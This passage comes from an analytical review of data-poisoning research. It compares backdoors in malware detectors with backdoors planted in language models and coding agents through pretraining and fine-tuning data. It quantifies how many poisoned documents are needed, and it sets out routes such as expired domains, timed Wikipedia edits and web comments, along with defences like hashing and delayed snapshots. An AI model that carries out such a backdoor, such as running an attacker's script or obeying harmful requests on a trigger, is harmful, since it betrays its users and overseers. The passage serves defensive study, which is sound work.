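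The researchers built triggers in two ways. The crude way takes the most influential features one at a time and gives each a value that is rare or that gives the model little evidence. After three or four features, the combination no longer matches any real program. The blended way starts with a value that is common in goodware, keeps only the files that have it, and repeats the process on those files, so the finished combination already occurs in hundreds or thousands of real programs.

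The team then measured how much marked malware the poisoned detector still caught, counting only malware that the clean detector had recognised. The score therefore starts at 100%, and the attacker wants to lower it. The table gives the results for one crude trigger against the decision trees, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned files | 4 features in the trigger | 8 features | 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
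| 1,500 (0.25%) | 65.9% | 30.9% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 (0.5%) | 55.9% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 6,000 (1%) | 40.3% | 2.8% | 0.02% |
| 12,000 (2%) | 20.1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

People usually quote the result for 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set, with an eight-feature trigger. The detector then caught less than 3% of the malware carrying the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary test files stayed at 98.6%. But 1,500 files with a 16-feature trigger did slightly more damage, so the 1% figure depends on the trigger as much as on the detector.

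With the neural network, however, more poison made the attack weaker when the trigger was a crude one of 16 features. The network caught 21% of marked malware after 3,000 poisoned files and 54% after 12,000. The paper doesn't explain this, but it reports that trigger size mattered more for this model than the amount of poison. With a blended trigger of 128 features, the network caught less than 1% of marked malware at every amount tested.

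All these figures assume an attacker who can set any of EMBER's 2,351 features to any value found in goodware. That would be hard to do in a working program, because most of the features are hashed summaries, which are very hard to control, and many of the others depend on one another. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that could change 17 features of a Windows program. They describe the attack as only slightly weaker under this limit, but the difference looks larger in the runs they used to test defences. After 6,000 poisoned files, the decision trees still caught 56% to 59% of malware carrying a crude trigger and 83% of malware carrying a blended one.

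An attacker may also know less about the victim. When the team designed a 17-feature trigger on one type of model and used it against the other, the victim caught about 55% of marked malware. Their weakest attacker, who also had only a fifth of the training data and used a blended trigger, reduced detection by about 11% with 1% of the training set poisoned and by about 40% with 4%.

### Labels and filters

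Clean-label poisoning fails if the trigger itself makes a harmless program look malicious. Severi and colleagues therefore added their 17-feature triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the modified programs in a sandbox, an isolated system that monitors what a program does and classifies it as harmless or malicious.

With the trigger designed for the decision trees, the tool succeeded on 75 of the 100 harmless programs. Nearly all the failures in the test were programs already larger than the file size the trigger required. The sandbox still judged all 75 harmless, and antivirus engines from ESET and Norton did not change their verdicts on the marked harmless programs either.

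Marking did more harm to the malware. Only 61% to 66% of the successfully marked malicious programs still behaved maliciously, whereas the sandbox had flagged 93% of the originals. This is only a minor obstacle for attackers, because they can test their files and release only those that work.

The team then tried three ways of removing the poison before training. They assumed the defender knew that the attacker would choose influential features, so each method looked only at the 32 most important ones. The most successful was an isolation forest, which looks for items that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. Against the crude triggers, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with 11,000 to 15,000 genuine harmless ones, and detection of marked malware rose back above 99%. Against the blended trigger, it found only 204 of the 6,000 in the decision-tree test and 175 in the neural-network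 test.

The other two methods worked poorly even against crude triggers. One grouped similar files and treated tight clusters as suspicious. It removed at most 3,825 of the poisoned files, while discarding between 93,000 and 138,000 harmless programs, roughly a third or more of those in the training set. In one test on the neural network, this filtering made the attack stronger.

The blended poison that escaped the isolation forest was also weak, which makes the result less worrying for defenders. Even before any filtering, the decision trees caught 83% of marked malware. An attacker limited to 17 features had to choose between a strong trigger and a hidden one. An attacker who could use any features might avoid that tradeoff, because the decision trees caught less than 0.1% of malware marked with a blended 16-feature trigger. The team didn't test its filters against that attacker.

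The isolation forest also depended on the hint about which 32 features were most important. When it used all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

### Hiding one file, and false labels

Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, tried to hide one chosen piece of malware while the detector went on catching everything else, including close relatives of that file. They added three extra sections to the malware and to the harmless programs that most resembled it. (A section is a block of a Windows program, and an unused one doesn't change what the program does.)

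This took far more poison. On EMBER, reducing detection of the chosen file to zero required poisoning an average of 8.7% of the training set (about 52,000 files) for the decision trees and 7.5% (about 45,000 files) for a neural network. Poisoning about 4% was enough to halve detection. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than one percentage point.

Shapira and colleagues estimate that an attack on a real security company would take a few million files. They seem to assume that the attacker would need to poison the same share of a much larger corpus. They suggest that the attacker could upload the files through a botnet, or hide the trigger in a popular code library so that other people's programs carry it.

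False labels can do more damage with less data. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to modify real malware so that it would evade detectors, then added some of the modified files to a detector's training data. They varied these files' share of the training set, from 0.1% to 20%, and the proportion of them falsely labeled "harmless". The false labels simulate those a vendor would get from an engine that the modified files had already evaded.

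Before poisoning, the detector missed 26.1% of the modified files held back for testing. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because the detector's F1 score, which combines how much malware it catches with how often its alarms are right, was 0.996 both before and after.

The same added files could help or harm the detector, depending on how accurately they were labeled. When no more than 10% had false labels, the detector generally became better at catching modified malware. When 20% or more had false labels, it became worse at every amount tested.

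The increase from 26.1% to 92.8% was measured on a dataset with only 17 malware families and many similar files. A detector trained on it caught only 28% of the malware in the researchers' second, more varied dataset. On that dataset, the unpoisoned detector already missed 72.9% of the modified files, so poisoning could not increase the misses as much.

The 0.5% and 1% figures aren't directly comparable, because the two attacks require different things of the attacker. Severi and colleagues' attacker, who needed 1%, uploads harmless files with correct labels, which anyone can do. An attacker who wants malware labelled as harmless has to fool whoever assigns the labels, and most of the leading antivirus products on VirusTotal resisted the files that Košťál and Jureček made.

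### From 0.1% to 250 documents

Early research on pretraining also measured poisoned data as a share of the training set. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reported tests on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then fine-tuned it on clean data to be helpful and safe.

The researchers tested four attacks. Three used a trigger, each meant to make the model do one of the following: produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or obey harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to prefer one product over another or to believe false facts, much like the brand-preference test by Graf and colleagues. All except the attack involving harmful requests had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The gibberish attack still worked after fine-tuning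 when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

Every model in the study trained on 100 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of the data always meant planting 100 million tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the share of poisoned data or the number of planted tokens mattered. If the share matters, an attacker would need to plant a billion tokens to poison 0.1% of a one-trillion-token training set, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

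For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount.

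The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. A poisoned document usually began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

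Adding 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but the attack failed with 100. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack needed a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have required more than 5,000 documents.

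The 2024 study is roughly consistent with this. Its gibberish attack had a clear effect at one million or more planted tokens but not at 100,000. In the newer experiments, the threshold is between 100 and 250 documents, or about 170,000 to 420,000 tokens. The comparison is inexact because the poisoned documents had different formats and the earlier team measured the effect after fine-tuning.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean data. The rarity of the trigger may also help the attack. If a phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary text, training on a billion more tokens of it does little to make the model unlearn what follows the phrase.

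A second backdoor, tested on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, made the model switch from English to German when triggered. The experiment resumed Pythia's training from the halfway point and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data for the attack to work. A real attacker's documents would probably be scattered across batches anyway.

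### The same test in fine-tuning

The difference between the share of poisoned data and the number of poisoned examples is easiest to see in fine-tuning, where the datasets are small. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. In all three, the English-to-German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

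They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The results fit this formula, where *n* is the size of the set and *β* is the number of poisoned examples:

*success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)*

As *β* grows, 0.86^*β* shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards its ceiling of 86%. Under the formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000, so a set 100 times larger needs only four more. The authors warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so it is best read as a description of the range they tested.

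The number of poisoned examples needed still depends on how the developer trains the model. One factor is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, raising it to 16 times its lowest setting cut the number needed from 90 to 20. The order of the examples also matters: when all the poisoned ones came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

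Later training can also remove the backdoor. The team took GPT-3.5 models that had learned to answer in German and trained them on German questions with English answers. With 100 such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. But these examples opposed the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have little reason to write them. Ordinary safety training similarly teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which may be why the backdoor for harmful requests did not survive it in the 2024 study.

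### Does the fixed number extend to agents?

Producing gibberish and switching language unexpectedly are simple behaviours. A backdoor in an agent has to produce a working command and survive the training that turns a text model into an agent.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a script from the attacker's address. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in the victim's own request.

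The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command. By that generous measure, the largest agent's backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% of those with the rare string. On comparable prompts without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three trained on the same poison and the same amount of text. The result supports the idea that larger models learn more from each poisoned document, but it can't show whether the attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned documents.

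The team tried smaller amounts of poison on the largest model, using the rare string. At the full 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the finished agent issued the command on 20% of prompts. At 0.01% it did so on 0.8%, and at 0.0005%, or only 2,500 documents, on 1.4%. Each rate comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

Hu and colleagues used ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed, but their backdoor barely worked. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Hu and colleagues measured the effect after three stages of clean training, while the 250-document result comes from models with no later training. They also didn't test small amounts of poisoned data with their much stronger file-path trigger. Still, there is no evidence yet that 250 documents could plant a working backdoor in an agent.

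The fixed-number rule has therefore held for three behaviours: writing gibberish, switching language and, in fine-tuning only, obeying harmful requests. A fixed phrase triggered each one. The file-path trigger is more flexible, since it worked equally well on paths absent from the poisoned documents, but the agent still only had to reproduce one memorised command. Neither team tested a behaviour that adapts to context, such as adding a different security flaw to each program, and both describe more complex attacks as an open question.

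### Damage to the model as a whole

A backdoor is a narrow change, and poison can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this general damage and did not measure whether any backdoor worked. They trained pairs of language models, one clean and one poisoned, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, *Δ*, roughly followed a power law:

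*Δ ≈ C × ε^a*

Here *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* is a constant. Oddly, the exponent *a* was not a whole number. The authors prove that if the training objective changes smoothly as poison is added, the damage should generally grow with the square of the share. This is because a small step in any direction from the best clean solution barely increases the error. A tenth of the poison should therefore do about a hundredth of the harm.

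To explain the odd exponent, they built a simplified model of learning from data with rare but extreme values. Its exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter. If the amount of data and the number of parameters grow in proportion, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2), where a larger *q* means fewer extreme values. If data is plentiful relative to the number of parameters, it is 2 − 2/*q*. With *q* = 4, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth reduces the damage about fivefold in the first case and about thirtyfold in the second.

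This is consistent with the 250-document result. Halder and colleagues describe how average performance falls as the poisoned share grows, while a backdoor affects inputs that hardly ever occur. In a large enough corpus, 250 poisoned documents could leave a working backdoor while barely affecting average performance, so a developer can't rule one out by checking the model's general quality.

### Which rule holds for malware classifiers?

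The table compares the main experiments. The last column shows whether the researchers varied the amount of clean data independently of the number of poisoned items.

| Experiment | Poisoned items | Share of training set | Clean data varied separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, eight-feature trigger | 6,000 files | 1% | No |
| Shapira and colleagues, one hidden file | 45,000 to 52,000 files | 7.5% to 8.7% | No |
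| Košťál and Jureček, false labels | Not given | 0.5% | No |
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, gibberish | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | No |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 250 documents | 0.00016% to 0.007% | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples | 0.05% to 9% | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues, agents | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% | No |

None of the three malware papers tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of files. The image-model test by Carlini and colleagues didn't either, since it replaced 1,000 pictures per target in a single dataset. Severi and colleagues also attacked detectors for two other kinds of file. For PDFs, poisoning 1.5% of the training set reduced detection of marked malware to 21%. The whole dataset had only 10,000 PDFs, so that was at most 150 files. This is consistent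 with a fixed share, because 1.5% is close to the 1% used on EMBER, while 150 files is far fewer than the 6,000 used there. But the PDF detector was also a different kind of model with different features and a different trigger, and any of these could explain the result.

There are arguments for both a fixed number and a fixed share. A crude trigger matches no real program, so adding more real programs would give a detector little evidence against it, just as more ordinary text does little to weaken a rare phrase. That favours a fixed number. But EMBER's standard detector has 100 trees with at most 31 end points each. Training places those few splits where they reduce the most errors, and a pattern found in 6,000 files is less likely to get one among 60 million files than among 600,000. That favours a fixed share, at least for a detector that doesn't grow with its data, as the language models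 in the 250-document experiment did.

In the missing experiment, researchers would put the same 6,000 marked files into training sets of, say, 60,000, 600,000 and 3 million programs and check whether detection of marked malware falls equally far in each. The result would help a vendor with a corpus of 60 million files judge whether an attacker needs something like 600,000 files or only 6,000.

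## How does an outsider's access compare in the two settings?

How much poison an attack needs matters only relative to how much an outsider can deliver. No published work appears to compare malware collections with web-scale training data on this point, although some of the same people have studied both. Hyrum Anderson helped build EMBER and later co-wrote the study of expired domains and timed edits. He then worked on *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST that sets out common terms for poisoning and other attacks. He worked on it with Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the 2020 backdoor paper on malware classifiers, and Xander Davies, who co-wrote the 250-document study.

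### Four ways in

The table compares uploading a file to a multi-scanner with three routes into pretraining data.

| | File upload | Expired domain | Timed Wikipedia edit | Web comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may contribute? | Anyone | Anyone who buys the domain | Anyone, within edit limits and bans | Anyone, where a page accepts comments |
| Can they know the item will be used? | No, but they see the engines' verdicts | Yes, by anyone who downloads the full list without checking hashes | Partly: they can estimate when the article will be copied | No |
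| How long must control last? | Until a vendor copies the file | Until the downloads the attacker wants to reach | Until the article is copied, ideally under an hour | Until a crawler visits, at an unknown date |
| Who sets the label? | Antivirus engines | The dataset's maintainer, through a fixed caption | Nobody | Nobody |
| What does entry cost? | Nothing per file, plus the work of making it | $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M in 2023 | Nothing, but many edits need many accounts | Nothing, plus software for posting in bulk |
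| What trace remains? | The file itself | A change of owner and of image | A public edit history | The text, if an archive saved the page |

Such open access is unusual. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), practitioners reported that outsiders had little access to their training data, whereas most poisoning papers assumed an attacker who could alter 10% to 30% of it. But the survey measured access to the finished training set, and the paper notes that someone might still tamper with data at its public source. Antivirus vendors and foundation-model developers both collect from public sources on a large scale, so the survey provides little evidence about their risk.

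The routes differ in what the attacker can find out. Someone who uploads a file soon sees how dozens of antivirus engines classify it and can change it and try again, but never learns whether a vendor trained on it. A commenter can test a draft against the filters the Allen Institute has published, but not against a company's private ones. Someone who buys an expired domain knows the most, because the dataset lists the exact address that downloaders will request. Carlini and colleagues logged at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month, so someone who held its domains for a year could have expected to reach about 120 downloads.

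Traces help an investigator only if someone kept the original material. The mutated ransomware samples that AVID (2023) lists all had the same compile time, which McAfee could see because it had the files. Wikipedia keeps every edit, including those that volunteers have undone. But a domain's owner can serve a poisoned picture for a month and then take it down. Unless a downloader kept the picture, the registration record would show only that the domain had changed owners.

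### Can the uploader choose the label?

Severi and colleagues assumed that an uploader cannot control the labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against that assumption in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*.

An antivirus engine may base its verdict on a few telltale bytes, while a classifier trained on engine verdicts usually weighs features of the whole file. Changing those bytes can therefore reverse the engine's verdict while barely changing the features the classifier uses. The researchers exploited this by disguising malware so that engines passed it, and by adding fragments of malware to harmless programs so that engines flagged them. A classifier trained on enough of these files also mislabels the unmodified originals.

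The team counted a file as harmless only if all 13 antivirus engines they used passed it. They then trained eight kinds of detector on about 169,000 files and tried to make them misjudge 60 chosen programs, half of them malicious. With about five doctored copies of each program in the training data, the detectors misjudged 56% of the programs on average. With about 100 copies of each, which is 0.06% of the training set per program, they misjudged 92%. The detectors' average F1 score on ordinary files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

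The 0.06% figure could be misleading by itself, because poisoning all 60 programs at once brought the total to 3.7% of the training set. But the team also tested a sample of the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product, one at a time. About 100 copies were enough to make all eight detectors misjudge either one.

The attack was less successful on the real VirusTotal, where the team submitted 30 doctored harmless programs and 30 doctored malware files. Average detections rose from 0 to 25.9 for the harmless programs and fell from 52.4 to 29.4 for the malware. EMBER would leave out a file with either new average as ambiguous. EMBER2024 labels a file as malware if at least five unrelated engines detect it, so it would probably mislabel the harmless programs but still label the malware correctly. The VirusTotal results therefore support the claim that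 attackers can make harmless software look malicious, but not yet that they can make malware look harmless.

Yang and colleagues also assumed that the vendor collects the doctored files, but they did not measure how often that happens. Nobody has published a malware equivalent of the estimate that 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into training data.

### Reach against need

The next table compares what an outsider could reach with what an attack needed in a test. The comparison is only illustrative, because the figures come from different years and involve different models and goals.

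| Route | Within reach | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domains, LAION-400M | About 41,000 images (0.01%) | 1,000 images for one target |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | About 44,000 documents per billion in the corpus | 250 documents |
| Web comments | One document for every 770 pages tried | 250 documents, or about 190,000 pages tried |
| Malware uploads | Not measured | 100,000 to 1 million files, if a corpus of 10 to 100 million must be 1% poisoned |

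At first sight, web data looks much easier to poison than a malware corpus. Each row needs qualifying, though.

The 41,000 images are on the domains that give the most images per dollar, so they may not include the 1,000 images whose captions suit the attacker's target.

The Wikipedia figure combines two estimates. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the pool from which the Allen Institute drew Olmo 3's training data, and an attacker could poison an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia if there were no edit limits or bans. Multiplying the two gives 0.004% of the pool, or about 434,000 of its 9.97 billion documents. Nobody could make that many edits unnoticed, but an attacker needs only 250 to last. At a success rate of 6.5%, that would take about 3,850 edits, each timed for its own article. According to *Olmo 3*, the final training mix used only 64% of the pool's encyclopedia documents,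 which raises the number of edits needed to about 6,000.

*OLMo* (2024), the paper that introduced the first OLMo model, lists 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia and 2,180 billion from web pages. Wikipedia's share of the data is therefore less than 0.2%, and an attacker could poison about 0.01% of the whole dataset through it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* gives much higher figures, with Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data and 0.27% of the dataset open to poisoning. Souly and colleagues repeat the 0.27%. The lower figure for Wikipedia's share is more credible because it comes from the dataset's makers.

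Wikipedia's share has also shrunk as training sets have grown. According to Carlini and colleagues, it supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later dataset. It supplies 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mix. Wikipedia is therefore a far weaker route for an attack that needs a fixed share of the data, but little has changed for one that needs a fixed number of documents, since the first OLMo dataset and Olmo 3's pool both have between six and seven million encyclopedia documents.

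The 190,000 pages include those where nobody can post comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would need to post about 6,300 comments, assuming that a crawler visits before anyone deletes them. But the 250 documents in the experiment held about 420,000 tokens, while 250 comments as short as those that Graf and colleagues tested would hold perhaps 12,000. It is unclear whether so little text could plant the same backdoor.

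### If the need is wrong

The malware row is based on the untested assumption that the attack needs a fixed share of the corpus. If 6,000 files are always enough, the requirement falls by a factor of 17 to 170. That is less than three times the roughly 2,300 crafted files that reached Microsoft in two waves in 2013, whereas a million files would be more than VirusTotal received on an average day in 2021. The apparent advantage of web data could therefore come largely from measuring one attack by number and the other by share.

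The attacker's goal makes at least as much difference. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, about 100 doctored copies made detectors misjudge one chosen program. In a corpus of 10 to 100 million files, the same attack would take 6,000 to 60,000 files if it depends on the share poisoned, which was 0.06% in the experiment, but still only about 100 if it depends on the number. The experiment used only one size of training set, so it can't settle which is right. It does show that not every attack on a malware detector needs to poison 1% of the training set. The 1% attack hides any malware that carries the trigger, which is more useful to the attacker than one misjudged file.

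Web data can also look safer when the attacker's goal is harder. Even with about 500,000 poisoned documents, the smallest agent that Hu and colleagues trained responded to the rare-string trigger in only about 1% of single attempts after fine-tuning. At the 0.13% rate, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 385 million pages to get that many documents into a corpus. Timed Wikipedia edits could reach only 434,000 documents, even without limits or bans.

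The estimates of how much training data an attacker could poison through expired domains and Wikipedia edits also predate LAION-400M's hashes and Wikimedia's new exports. The estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs come from models far smaller than today's largest.

### What the attacker gets out of it

A malware author can profit from a single file that a detector misses. A backdoor is more useful because the same trigger can hide many pieces of malware from every detector that learned it. Severi and colleagues say that a backdoor takes more work at the outset but gives the attacker a general way to evade detection.

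To poison a detector, an attacker has to wait for a vendor to collect the files, retrain its model and ship it to customers, and must hold back the marked malware until then. Changing the malware itself is often quicker. Košťál and Jureček produced one set of 44,347 modified malware files, 98.35% of which evaded the standard EMBER classifier without any poisoning. Their tests on VirusTotal showed that commercial products are harder to fool, so a backdoor may still be worthwhile for someone planning many attacks on one vendor's customers.

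Other attackers want a detector to block harmless software. Yang and colleagues call this defamation, and its victims include the software's developer and users. The incidents vendors have described are mostly of this kind, but that doesn't show attackers prefer it. Customers complain about false alarms, whereas malware that evades a detector may go unnoticed, and a vendor that finds it may not suspect the training data.

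Web poisoners usually have to wait longer and know less about the result. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its training data has no web pages from after December 2024, and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. A comment planted on a web page would have taken at least ten months to reach users, and a timed Wikipedia edit more than two and a half years. Ordinary fine-tuning might also remove the effect before release. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a false story next week would do better to plant a page for its search tool to find, as the journalist who invented a hot-dog championship did.

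Graf and colleagues consider two broad aims for a web poisoner: influencing a model's users and making the model worse. Influence can justify a long wait, for example when a government has a lasting interest in how models describe a war, or when a company wants chatbots to recommend its products. The poisoner doesn't need to choose a victim, and one model may answer questions for millions of people.

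Degrading a model's overall performance takes much more poisoned data than planting a backdoor. Halder and colleagues wanted to measure overall damage, so they used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do. For a campaign such as Poison Fountain, whose members want to harm AI systems as a whole, a bigger training set does dilute the poison. The 14 documents that Common Crawl stored in six months are negligible at that scale.

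Of a web poisoner's possible goals, planting a backdoor in a coding agent offers the reward most like a malware author's. A single success could run the attacker's program on a victim's computer without the need to persuade anyone. This goal also required the most poisoned documents in the published experiments. An attacker who pursues it may find it easier to publish a poisoned model or fine-tuning dataset than to post hundreds of thousands of comments.

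## Which of the security vendors' intake controls carry over?

After the crafted-file attacks of 2013, Microsoft changed how its antivirus systems took in files. That October, Batchelder and Jia told competitors that the company had tightened its simplest signatures and was watching for anomalies in reports from customers' machines. It also wanted anyone who shared samples to attest to where they came from. Its automation would stop giving "credit" for detections, which seems to mean that another vendor's verdict would no longer count against a file.

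These are intake controls, checks that a company makes on material before learning from it, and most of them have some counterpart for AI training data. The slides don't report how well any of the changes worked. Kaspersky says in a white paper that the right conditions and protection can avert attacks on machine-learning detectors, but outsiders can't verify such claims without a published test.

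### Matching items by hash

The junk files of 2013 showed that an outsider could match the short checksum in Microsoft's simplest signatures, so Microsoft began to require a matching SHA-1 value. SHA-1 is a cryptographic hash, designed so that nobody can feasibly build a file that matches a given hash value. Outsiders can judge this change without relying on Microsoft's account because the protection comes from the mathematics of the hash.

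The same control protects a list of image addresses. The six datasets that added image hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the split-view problem use a newer type, SHA-256. Carlini's team added the check to img2dataset. It also put backup copies of the hashes online for datasets whose original or nearly original files it still had.

If the hashes predate any attack, the check stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards a lot of good data. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million were identical to the originals, so the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62%. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, and the team searched this dataset and found no attack among the changes.

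An antivirus vendor avoids most of this drawback because it can analyse a file whose hash matches nothing in its records, and may find the new sample useful. A developer has no comparable routine analysis for an image whose hash doesn't match the recorded one, so the usual choice is to keep the image or drop it.

A perceptual hash would keep more of the pictures, because it tolerates changes such as resizing. But that tolerance also lets an attacker alter a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

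Microsoft uses loose matching, but gives it a smaller role. *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) describes a detector that combines many models. Three of them use fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when files are similar, and the detector treats their scores as only part of the evidence. A dataset builder could likewise use perceptual hashes to choose which changed images to inspect more closely.

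Hash checks also assume that the list is genuine. Someone who hijacked a maintainer's account could give one downloader a clean list and another a doctored one, each with hashes that matched its pictures. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every address, caption and hash, like the logs of certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Downloaders could then confirm that they had all received the same list.

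### Waiting before trusting an item

Antivirus vendors have to block threats quickly. In one small attack that Parikh and colleagues describe, malware reached most of its targets in central and western Canada within five and a half hours. Labels for training data can be assigned much later. EMBER2024, for example, allowed at least 30 days before accepting a file as harmless.

In *Doing The Homework*, Kaspersky (2012) described how it verified its most sophisticated detections before relying on them. The company sometimes sent customers a "silent" detection, which could match files on their machines without alerting anyone. Once its online service confirmed that the detection was ready, the product switched it to normal use.

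The only evidence that silent trials work comes from Kaspersky itself. According to its post, only Microsoft did better on false positives across 24 tests by four testing centres in 2011. But Kaspersky compiled that comparison, and the ranking reflects all of its precautions against false positives, not just silent trials. Five months after the post, Kaspersky's products blocked genuine programs because doctored copies had entered its malware database. Kaspersky may not have put those detections through a silent trial, but its precautions as a whole evidently failed to prevent the errors.

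Time also helps with Wikipedia, because volunteers remove most vandalism if they get the chance. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikimedia could copy articles in random order, so that nobody could predict when the program would reach a particular page. Suppose the copying takes 24 hours and volunteers catch vandalism after 2.5 hours, the average that the team gives for the English edition. A bad edit then enters the snapshot only if the program happens to copy the page during those 2.5 hours:

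*share of articles protected = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896*

The paper gives the result as 89.5%. By the same formula, spreading the copying over 48 hours would protect about 95%.

The estimate is probably optimistic. About one reversion in ten takes more than a day. Those slow cases alone bring the average to at least 2.4 hours, so the true average is likely more than 2.5. The formula also assumes the vandal gives up after one reversion. Someone with enough accounts could keep restoring the edit, and ten edits lasting 2.5 hours each would cover the whole day.

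Random order would leave about 10.5% of articles exposed. This isn't directly comparable with the 6.5% that the team estimated an attacker could poison under the predictable order of 2022, because only the 6.5% figure counts every doubtful case as a failure for the attacker. A fairer baseline is an attacker who could time edits to within an hour of the copying, and who would succeed with roughly the 32% of edits that last longer than an hour. Random order would reduce that success rate by about two-thirds.

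Carlini and colleagues consider a waiting period more comprehensive. Wikimedia would copy an article, apply any corrections that trusted moderators made during the wait, and then release the copy. It would leave out edits that anyone else made during that time, so an attacker couldn't use the delay to delete good text. About 50% of reversions come within five minutes and 90% within a day, so extending the wait from five minutes to a day would cut the share of vandalism that gets through from 50% to 10%.

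Those percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they leave out vandalism that nobody noticed. Attackers could also choose quiet articles, or languages with few moderators, where a day might not be enough to catch their edits.

Even so, a day's delay would hardly affect a model developer. When Olmo 3 came out, its copy of Wikipedia was more than two years old. Developers could also act without Wikimedia. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so a developer using an old dump could look up which of its article versions volunteers soon reverted, and drop them.

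The open web has no comparable group of people correcting other people's pages. Graf and colleagues propose comparing successive crawls of a page and treating it as riskier if new comments have appeared, but they haven't tested the idea. The comparison would miss any comment posted before the crawler's first visit, and about a third of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 release came from addresses that were new to the crawler. Waiting wouldn't help much on an abandoned blog, where a planted comment can stay up for years. Olmo 3's deduplication rule even makes recent changes more likely to be included, because it keeps the newest of several near-identical pages.

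### Weighing the source

A program's digital signature gives an antivirus vendor one clue to who published it. The publisher signs the program with a secret key, and a certificate from a recognised authority ties that key to the publisher's name. Microsoft (2014) told developers that signing was the fastest way to earn a good reputation with its cloud service, because one file's good reputation could pass to every file signed with the same key. It also warned them not to let anyone sign malware with that key.

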